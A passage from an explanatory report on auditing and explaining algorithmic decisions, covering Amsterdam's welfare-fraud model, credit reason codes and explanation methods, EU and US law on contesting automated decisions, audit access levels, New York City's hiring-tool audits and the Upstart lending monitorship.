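Each group now has a weighted total of 50 for each label, so nationality no longer helps to predict which label an applicant has. The individual labels have not changed. If a caseworker wrongly marked a non-Western applicant as suspicious, that mark stays in the data with a smaller weight.

On the earlier test data, the method nearly equalized the share of wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants, the groups it targeted. But the difference in how often a flag was wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

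It then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction: women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse also found that the model sent more people for investigation than before, and that its flags were hardly more likely to be correct than those of caseworkers.

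The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that wrongful flags fell, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse has stronger evidence on performance because it published the counts behind its conclusions. But "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias test. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

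November 2023 is the best date for the project's abandonment, though sources disagree. Late that month the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The council agreed on 17 April, which must have been in 2024 because the final evaluation took place at the end of 2023. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives an end date of September 2023, which fits the end of the pilot's live use. Only Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* places the decision in autumn 2024, and Lighthouse's own detailed methodology contradicts that.

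Amsterdam then went back to using caseworkers, although the project had found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision".

### Why 0.56 may have meant 0.09

More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applications. A model trained on those cases will overestimate the risk in ordinary applications, by an amount that can be roughly estimated.

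Suppose that exactly 50% of the training cases and 7% of real applications were truly worth investigating. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. The average odds in the training data were 1, so this applicant's features multiplied the odds by 1.27. Among real applicants, the average odds are 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075. The same features then give

1.27 × 0.075 ≈ 0.096

which is a probability of about 0.09. An applicant exactly at the cutoff would be barely more likely than average to need investigating. To refer only people with a real chance above 0.56, the city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94.

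This assumes that the model was calibrated on its training data, so that 56% of the cases it scored at 0.56 were positive. It also assumes that the two rates are correct, but 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, and the city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications it investigates. If half of the flagged 7% deserved investigation and nobody else did, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of about 0.04 that an applicant deserved investigation. The probability would be higher if caseworkers missed many cases.

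The last assumption is that cases worth investigating look the same in both groups, and that cases not worth investigating do too. That is doubtful, because the training data includes only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. The honest people among them probably looked more suspicious than honest applicants usually do. If so, a high score is stronger evidence against an ordinary applicant than against someone in the training data, and the true figure is above 0.09.

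The exact number is therefore uncertain, but the direction fits the pilot, in which the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse considers this part of the failure easy to fix by raising the cutoff. In an additive model, subtracting 2.59 from the constant is just as easy and makes the same adjustment under the same assumptions. Neither change would affect the model's ranking of applicants, so neither directly remedies bias between groups.

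### What the code revealed and what took outcome data

Amsterdam gave the journalists unusually good access, handing over documents, code and several versions of its model soon after the request. They could see all 15 features, confirm that nationality and gender were not among them, and calculate a score for an invented applicant. When Lighthouse investigated a similar system in Rotterdam, that city said it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

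They also learned the cutoff from their access to the model, and learned from the documentation that the training data didn't match real applications. Someone with both could have predicted before the pilot that the model would flag too many people, but not which groups it would wrongly flag, because the curves don't show how the features are distributed among men and women or which flagged applicants had done nothing wrong.

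To do that, the journalists needed outcomes for real people, but European data protection law prevented the city from sharing them. So the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned only totals. These covered eight demographic characteristics, the training data, the pre-pilot test, the pilot, and the model before and after reweighting.

Lighthouse acknowledges weaknesses in this arrangement. The city could have returned false numbers, although nothing suggested that it did, and the results largely matched its internal reports. More worrying, the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and some of its figures for the reweighted model differed from those it had published by more than rounding would explain. Totals for one characteristic at a time also can't reveal a problem that affects only, say, women with a migration background.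 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of gap.

Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. A first step would be to break down the gap between groups by feature. In an additive model, the difference between two groups' average log-odds is the sum of the differences in each term's average contribution. If the number of addresses on file added 0.30 on average for non-Dutch applicants and 0.10 for Dutch ones, it would account for 0.20 of the gap. The city could run this calculation on its own computers for both the earlier test and the pilot, and share a short list of averages for each. Comparing the lists would show which features' contributions had changed. To learn whether people with many addresses make more mistakes on their applications, the city would have to investigate a random sample of applicants, including those whom neither the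 model nor a caseworker had flagged.

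## Reasons given to the person affected

A borrower or welfare applicant can't run the tests that journalists ran with Amsterdam's help. She usually gets a letter instead. In American lending, the letter contains reason codes, short standard statements of the factors that lowered her credit score. A lender can work these out exactly if the score is additive.

### Points lost against a reference

The nurse with b = 0.40 has irregular pay dates, which led the lender's network to estimate a at 0.50 instead of 0.60. She has 609 points, three below the cutoff.

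To find its reasons, the lender compares her points for each input with those of a reference applicant, then lists the inputs by how many points she lost. The order depends on the reference:

| Reference applicant | Lost on income stability | Lost on share of limit used | First reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible (a = 1, b = 0) | 29 | 35 | high card use |
| Average approved (a = 0.80, b = 0.30) | 17 | 9 | low income stability |

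Both rows are correct. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law on credit records, requires some notices to list the "key factors" behind a credit score in order of their effect on it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau quotes the definition of "key factors" in a circular on credit notices (CFPB, 2024), but the definition doesn't specify a baseline for measuring that effect.

The choice of reference affects what the nurse does next. If the letter gives high card use as the reason, she can pay off $176 on a card with a $5,000 limit and qualify, and she will probably never learn that the network's estimate of her income stability was wrong. If the letter gives low income stability, it identifies the incorrect estimate, but she can't check it because the letter leaves out both the lender's figure of 0.50 and its definition of income stability.

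She also has nobody outside the lender to ask. When a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. That would help if her card balance were wrong, but no outside company recorded her income stability, because the lender's own network estimated it.

### When a reason is specific enough

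The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the act and Regulation B, which implements it, the reasons must be specific, be the main ones, and accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. NCLC (2026), a consumer law organisation, points out that a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

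The CFPB's circular, first released in September 2023, gave examples of reasons that were too vague. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender used profession as a guide to future earnings. A lender that cuts a customer's credit line because of where she shops would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history". Under Regulation B itself, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

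In both the profession example and the nurse's case, the letter names what the lender was trying to estimate but omits the fact that lowered the estimate. By that reasoning, "low income stability" is too vague if the cause was the dates of the nurse's pay.

However, the lender can point out that its formula does score income stability, so the letter accurately describes a factor it scored. A lender with a single black box couldn't argue this so easily. A transparent final layer can therefore make a vague reason easier to defend, because it gives the lender a named factor to cite.

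A better letter would give the definition and the value: "We estimated that 10 of your last 20 pay packets were within 10% of their average." The nurse could check this against her payslips and find that the right number is 12. The lender could write that sentence without knowing how its network works.

### American law after the withdrawn guidance

The CFPB withdrew both of its circulars on this subject on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must still give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any. The later circular added the examples above.

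The legal duty remains, because the circulars only interpreted the law. NCLC still considers the CFPB's interpretation accurate, and the law firm Hudson Cook writes that the notice requirements "remain fully intact". An amendment to Regulation B has narrowed a separate rule against discouraging people from applying. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried*, that rule now covers only statements that would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment on a prohibited basis, such as race.

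The withdrawal matters most in borderline cases. The example about bank references still has the authority of Regulation B, but the one about professions was the CFPB's own. A court deciding whether "low income stability" is specific enough would have less official guidance than in 2024.

Regulators returned to AI in lending in November 2026, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports that the framework is not legally binding, although banks usually follow such guidance closely. Under the framework, examiners are not to treat AI as a unique risk.

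Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's AI guidance for banks does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Lenders already have to give reasons, so the audits would add more than the guarantee. An examiner could compare a sample of the letters sent to applicants with the model's inputs and find inaccurate reasons that no applicant could detect.

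The Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS. Specific reasons could help expose such proxies. A reason such as "too many changes of employer" might lead someone to ask which groups change employers most often, while "low income stability" would not prompt that question.

### Dividing an estimate among its inputs

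To tell the nurse why her estimate was 0.50, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One popular kind comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Here the players are the network's inputs, and they share out the difference between the nurse's estimate and a baseline. The share of input i is

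φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the network's estimate when the inputs in S have the nurse's values and the rest have the baseline's. So φᵢ is the average change in the estimate when input i switches to the nurse's value, over every order of switching the inputs one by one. The shares always add up to the difference between the nurse's estimate and the baseline's.

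Suppose the network uses only the amounts of an applicant's pay and the dates on which it arrives. The lender could take as its baseline a salaried clerk or another nurse with regular pay dates. These are the estimates it would need:

| Amounts from | Dates from | Baseline is the clerk | Baseline is the other nurse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| baseline | baseline | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| applicant | baseline | 0.60 | 0.60 |
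| baseline | applicant | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| applicant | applicant | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With two inputs, both weights in the formula are one half. Against the clerk, the shares are

amounts: ½ × [(0.60 − 0.90) + (0.50 − 0.70)] = −0.25

dates: ½ × [(0.70 − 0.90) + (0.50 − 0.60)] = −0.15

Together they make up the difference of −0.40. Against the other nurse, the same calculation gives −0.04 for amounts and −0.11 for dates.

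The lender could therefore truthfully give either the varying amounts or the irregular dates as the main reason. But the lender defined income stability by amounts alone, so the dates shouldn't affect the estimate at all. The dates are the main reason in the comparison with another nurse, but in the comparison with the clerk they come second to the amounts, which are a legitimate reason.

The final layer also depends on a baseline, but in a simpler way. For a weighted sum, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's. In the reason-code table, the baseline is the reference applicant, and the points are these Shapley values with the sign reversed and converted from log-odds. The mathematics is exact in both stages, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

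Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Some combinations match no real person, such as one that pairs the clerk's steady salary with the nurse's irregular dates. The training data may have included no similar case, yet the network's estimate for that combination affects the explanation a real person receives.

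### Different methods, different answers

Other methods can give different explanations from Shapley values, even for the same model and applicant. LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show how each input affects the output for cases close to hers. A counterfactual explanation describes a change, usually small, that would have reversed the decision.

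Suppose the network treats all pay more than three days off schedule the same, and the nurse's pay is usually about a week off. Moving her pay dates by a day would not change the estimate, so LIME would give dates a weight of about zero and identify amounts as the only factor that matters. Shapley values with the other nurse as baseline would give dates the larger share. A counterfactual explanation could be that the lender would have approved her if her pay had always arrived on time, since the estimate would then be 0.60.

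All three answers correctly describe the network, but one concerns small changes, another a comparison with one other person, and the third a change large enough to alter the outcome. An applicant who receives only one has no reason to suspect the others exist. The method also has to work on the model being explained. LIME's weighted sum may fit the network badly, which is Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another.

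In a factsheet on lenders' use of machine learning, FinRegLab (2026) lists steps lenders can take, including validating whether particular explanation techniques are reliable in particular contexts. The nurse's lender could train a copy of the network with a deliberate fault, such as a known penalty for irregular pay dates, and see which techniques detect it. This would identify techniques that routinely miss such faults, but it wouldn't stop a lender from choosing the most convenient of several accurate explanations. A builder can also make explanations look acceptable when the model is not.

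### Why an explanation is not a justification

Even a complete and accurate explanation leaves open whether the lender should have used the rule it describes. In an influential 2018 paper, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas argue that once people have been shown a model's rule, they usually judge it by intuition. They accept the rule if it fits a familiar story and become suspicious if it doesn't.

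People can't reliably judge a rule by whether it seems familiar. Familiar rules can be wrong, and machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns that people wouldn't expect. The nurse would probably object if she learned that irregular pay dates had counted against her, and under the lender's own definition of income stability she would be right. Irregular dates might still predict missed payments, since bills can fall due before the money arrives, but only repayment records could show whether that is so.

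Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document why they built a model as they did, including their choice of data and of what to predict. The lender would have to explain why it defined income stability by the size of pay packets and gave the result a weight of 2. American notice rules don't require this. According to the CFPB's circular, a lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant doesn't see how it relates to creditworthiness, but doesn't have to explain the connection.

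*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that an explanation that correctly shows a model's bias against a group is still faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually does. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a lender's decisions were fair just because its explanations are faithful.

Explanations might still help people notice mistakes. If a letter implied that steadier pay had lowered the nurse's score, she would have good reason to suspect a mistake. Two papers from 2026 examine how much such a suspicion can help her.

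### Whether an explanation can reveal a wrong decision

Both papers separate contesting a decision from recourse, which means finding out how to get a better result next time. Telling the nurse to pay off $176 is recourse, and assumes the refusal was right. To contest the refusal, she needs evidence that it was wrong.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two ways in which refusing an applicant a loan could be wrong by the lender's own standards. She might be someone who would have repaid, or her true probability of repaying, given the correct facts about her, might be above the lender's cutoff. The paper proves that three common kinds of explanation do not establish either error, even when she combines them with a correct intuition.

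A counterfactual can show a refused applicant that someone nearly identical would have been approved. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant with a = 0.552 and approve another with a = 0.554, both with b = 0.40. If two people this similar should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Any cutoff separates some nearly identical people, so even a perfect model can't give every such pair the same decision.

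LIME gives weaker evidence. If it fits the model closely enough and shows that steadier pay lowers the nurse's chances, when it should raise them, then the model's estimate is wrong for someone similar to her. But every decision about applicants like her could still be right, because estimates of 0.50 and 0.49 both lead to a refusal.

Anchors are short rules under which the model nearly always makes the same decision for similar cases. For example, a rule might state that the lender refuses 95% of applicants who have irregular pay dates and use more than 35% of their limit. Suppose that ten years in one job is enough to justify approval. If more than 5% of the similar cases fall under the rule and also have ten years in one job, the lender must have refused somebody it should have approved, though not necessarily the nurse.

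Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that these methods show only that the model makes an error on some case near the applicant's, and most models make errors somewhere. They consider one version of Shapley values even weaker evidence because it relies heavily on the model's output for cases far from hers. They recommend three other kinds of evidence.

The lender could train 100 equally good networks that differ only in choices such as the random starting weights, and report how many would approve a loan applicant. If 40 approve her and 60 refuse, one of the two groups must be wrong, so a network picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her, assuming the facts about her are correct. The split shows that her result depended partly on luck, but it doesn't mean that a refusal has a 40% chance of being mistaken, because the wrong networks may be the 40 that approved her.

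If an applicant proves that the lender used a wrong value, and the right value would have changed the result, the lender should reverse its decision unless it doubts its own model. To find such errors, she would need to see the data about her and try other values in the model.

The person affected may know relevant facts that the model ignores. A student accused of cheating can show earlier drafts of an essay, and a nurse applying for a loan might have a permanent contract or large savings that the lender's formula doesn't include. Adding evidence doesn't make decisions worse on average, provided the model makes the best use of it. But the lender has no model that includes her savings, so she has to persuade a person.

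A transparent final layer is most useful when a decision relies on an incorrect fact. With the published formula, the nurse can enter a = 0.60, which her payslips prove, and show that the lender would have approved her. Besides the formula, she needs only the definition of a and the value the lender used, which a reason code doesn't give her. She couldn't use the formula to test the network in the same way, because that requires running the network on altered bank statements.

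Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that all this could burden lenders, who might have to train several models that each meet strict standards, reveal commercially valuable information, and answer every applicant who sends in more evidence. But they argue that a right to contest decisions could be meaningless without such evidence, and that a lender unable to provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. This seems too strict for the disagreement test, which is expensive and shows little about one person, but telling applicants the values in a two-input formula costs almost nothing.

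### Which explanations a lender chooses to give

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They ask whether an explanation gives someone enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to reverse the decision. The right counterfactual can provide that evidence. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has grounds to demand a review.

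Sometimes the applicant needs further evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. He could use the fact that better results would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness caused his bad scores but didn't affect his work.

Someone also has to find the right counterfactual. An employer might reject a Black woman who would have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. Changing only her race or only her sex would miss this. With ten such characteristics, each with one alternative value, there are 1,023 combinations to check. The facts most useful for contesting a decision are also seldom useful for recourse, since people can't change their race or age to get a loan.

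This gives the decision maker a lot of choice. Huang and Grote cite work by Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh on "explanation hacking", in which an organisation picks the true explanations that suit it best. The nurse's lender could tell her that she would have qualified with a lower card balance, without mentioning her pay dates. The final layer doesn't prevent this, because her pay dates affect only the network's estimate and don't appear in the formula.

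Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of changes that they choose themselves. The nurse could ask what her estimate would be if her pay had always arrived on the 28th. An answer of 0.60 would show that the network had used the pay dates, which the lender's definition of income stability doesn't allow. One of the two estimates must then be wrong, and her payslips would show that it was the 0.50. She could do this only because the lender had defined the intermediate value in a way she could check.

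### What the EU court requires

European scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman said in 2017 that it did, while Wachter and colleagues said it did not. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

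An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing inadequate. CK wanted to know how the assessment had been produced. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that an Austrian court had already found Dun & Bradstreet's information insufficient. It was still unclear what information the company had to give her.

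The court held that she was entitled to a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her personal data the company had used and how. The explanation had to be clear enough for her to challenge the decision. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet this standard. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

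A company can't refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude all trade secrets from the right of access.

If the nurse's lender were in the EU, the formula 0.5 + 2a − 3b would therefore probably not be enough. It shows how the lender combined two numbers, but not that one of them came from her bank transactions or how the network used those transactions. An American reason code can stop at "low income stability", while the European standard seems to require an explanation of at least one earlier step. However, the judgment doesn't specify how companies should explain a network they don't understand. The lender could follow the court's suggestion by giving a counterfactual, but it could still choose the one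 about her card balance.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to more, including a limited chance to test other values in the model. They cite the right to contest a decision and a recital under which companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Their reading is reasonable, but it goes beyond what the court decided in CK's case.

The GDPR right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. The court read this condition broadly in its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21), but a lender whose staff seriously reconsider each case might fall outside it. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose provisions have applied since 20 November 2026, covers credit assessments that merely involve automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also provides for a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions.

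Besides an explanation, the directive lets a consumer give her point of view, ask for a person to intervene, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. This may be the most useful provision for the nurse, because she could bring her payslips to the review even if nobody at the lender could tell her why the network had returned 0.50.

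## What each kind of audit establishes

The nurse's payslips can correct one decision. Finding out how many other applicants the lender has misjudged in the same way requires an audit of the whole system, and what that audit can establish depends on what the auditor can see.

### Levels of access

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an end-to-end framework for internal audits, which organisations run on their own systems. Internal auditors can usually read the code and the data, but they work for the company they are checking, and the company decides whether anyone else learns the results. Outside auditors are more independent but usually see less.

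Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets auditors submit any input they like and read the output.
- Grey-box access adds some of the system's internal values.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model, and lets auditors retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access means information about how the company built and uses the system, such as code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

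*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. Both can be right, and the loan example shows what each further kind of access adds.

An auditor who sees only past decisions has less than black-box access. Suppose the lender approved 70% of men and 63% of women. The auditor can report that gap and test whether chance could explain it, but can't tell from the records whether the gap comes from the network, the card balances or the cutoff, or whether the refused women would have repaid.

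An auditor who can query the system freely can submit the nurse's application twice, once with her real pay dates and once with regular ones. If the lender refuses the first and approves the second, the auditor has proved that pay dates affect decisions. Failing to find such a case proves much less, because nobody can try every application. Casper and colleagues point out that queries don't let auditors study the parts of a system separately, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the network or the formula caused the difference. Developers who know the tests in advance can also adjust the system to pass them without fixing the problem.

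According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, an advantage of querying a system is that the results are guaranteed to match how it behaves in practice. That holds only if the lender lets the auditor query the same version it uses on applicants.

An auditor who has the formula and the values of a and b for each case has a form of grey-box access, and can check the two stages separately, which isn't possible with queries alone.

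With full access to the network, the auditor can calculate at once how the estimate responds to a small change in each input, instead of testing changes one by one. This makes it much faster to find applications that produce bad estimates. Full access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could predict from the values computed inside the chatbot whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence against such tailoring. An auditor could search the lender's network for traces of pay dates in the same way, although finding none might only mean that the search method was too weak. Even with complete knowledge of the network, the auditor wouldn't know how steady anyone's pay really was.

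Training data and labels show what the network learned from. If almost nobody in the data had irregular pay dates, the auditor would have found a likely cause of the nurse's bad estimate, but would still have to run the network to see how large such errors are. Journalists learned from documents of this kind that Smart Check's training cases did not resemble ordinary applications.

Repayment records are the most direct test of the lender's predictions. They cover only the people it approved.

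| What the auditor sees | What the audit can establish | What it can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past decisions | Approval rates for each group | Why the rates differ, or which refusals were wrong |
| Answers to free queries | That a particular change to an application changes the result | That no other fault exists, or which stage is responsible |
| The formula, with a and b for each case | That the lender applied its rule, and how much an error in a matters | That a and b are right |
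| The network | What the estimate depends on | That the estimate matches real pay |
| Training data and labels | Which people and outcomes the network learned from | How large the finished network's errors are |
| Repayments | Whether predictions hold for approved borrowers | How refused applicants would have done |

Companies often resist deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe several precautions. Auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors work on site, or run their analyses through a remote connection that doesn't let them copy the model. They could also develop their tests on a mock version and have the company run them on the real one. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers can't interpret the results without knowing it.

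### What 300 clean tests establish

Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Random sampling supplies such an assumption, which lets an auditor bound the failure rate.

Suppose the lender's system makes a certain mistake for 1% of applicants. The chance that an auditor who tests 300 random applicants never sees it is

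0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would be even less likely. After 300 tests without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. For n clean tests, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

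A limit of 1% may not be very reassuring, because if the lender makes 100,000 decisions a year, it could still make 1,000 mistakes. The limit is also much looser for a small group. If nurses are 5% of applicants, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them, and 15 clean results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 18% among nurses. An auditor who wants a tighter limit for nurses has to sample more of them.

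The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the test cases independently and at random from the people the lender will assess. It fails if the lender picks the cases, if many of them are nearly identical, or if next year's applicants differ from those tested.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial automated systems. Under Local Law 144, employers that use such tools in hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

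The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by its highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, auditors following the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. That comparison may be a poor guide to who gets an interview if the employer invites only the top 5%.

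This is an audit of outputs. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless but have ratios close to 1, and a low ratio doesn't by itself show that the tool rated anyone wrongly. American employment law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether the law gives job seekers any information. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

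Nobody can say how many of the employers without an audit report broke the law. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules other conclusions, and employers judge for themselves whether any of these is true. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because a missing report is not evidence of a violation. Two employers could use the same model and have different duties because they give its score different weights. In a two-stage system, a company can therefore exempt its upstream model from the audit by changing the final layer.

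The published impact ratios can't show how common low ratios are. Only nine of the 386 were below 0.8, but employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them. In a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The reports also left out about 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios concerned Indigenous people.

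The auditors also could not examine what might explain a low ratio. Most employers lease their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can inspect the vendor's model or training data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits under the law and built software to automate them. They list the reliability of the data and the impact ratio itself among the problems that other cities should address.

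In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is not surprising if applicants don't know that a tool has assessed them. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local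 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Better enforcement would produce more published ratios, but these would still measure outputs. Authorities that investigate a company's internal practices can examine more than outputs. Massachusetts settled with a student lender in 2025 after alleging that the lender had never tested its models for discriminatory effects, had used the default rates of applicants' colleges, and had given inaccurate reasons for refusals, according to National Law Review.

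### The monitorship of Upstart

College data also led to one of the most detailed public audits of a lending model. Upstart, an American online lending platform, uses a model that considers applicants' education. Two advocacy groups had accused such models of disadvantaging graduates of historically Black colleges, and in December 2020 Upstart agreed with them that the law firm Relman Colfax would test its model as an independent monitor. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the firm chose the tests after consulting both sides.

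Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) describes a system in which a machine-learning model predicts whether an applicant will default or repay early. A pricing program turns the predictions into an interest rate, and the platform refuses anyone whose rate is above every eligible lender's maximum. That last step is easy to follow, so the monitor concentrated on the model.

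The lender had no record of applicants' race, so the monitor estimated probabilities from surnames and addresses. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. The monitor then divided each group's approval rate by that of white applicants and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter, a stricter threshold than the 0.8 common in employment. Only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. This obliged the monitor to look for a fairer model that worked equally well, but it didn't prove illegal discrimination.

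Measuring the gap at each stage revealed a disparity that testing only the upstream model would have missed. In the first quarter of 2021, the difference in predicted default risk between Black and white applicants was below the monitor's threshold of 0.30 standard deviations, but the approval ratio was low enough to count as a disparity. A cutoff can have this effect. If two groups' scores differ by 0.25 standard deviations and half of the first group clears the cutoff, only about 40% of the second will, which is a ratio of 0.8.

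The monitor, Relman Colfax, also checked whether any input was a proxy for race by training simple models to predict applicants' race from Upstart's inputs. The models had F1 scores of 0.495 and 0.480, compared with 0.434 for guessing from the overall racial proportions alone. Relman Colfax concluded that no single input was a strong predictor of race. But the test couldn't show whether Upstart's model combined individually harmless inputs into a strong predictor, so the monitor suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its model against those of a more interpretable one.

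Relman Colfax's third report (2022) describes the search for a fairer model. The monitor tried many combinations of inputs and settings, and compared the resulting errors using Upstart's own measure, which covers both default and early repayment. Two candidates stood out:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | better | at least 0.90 |
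| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false.

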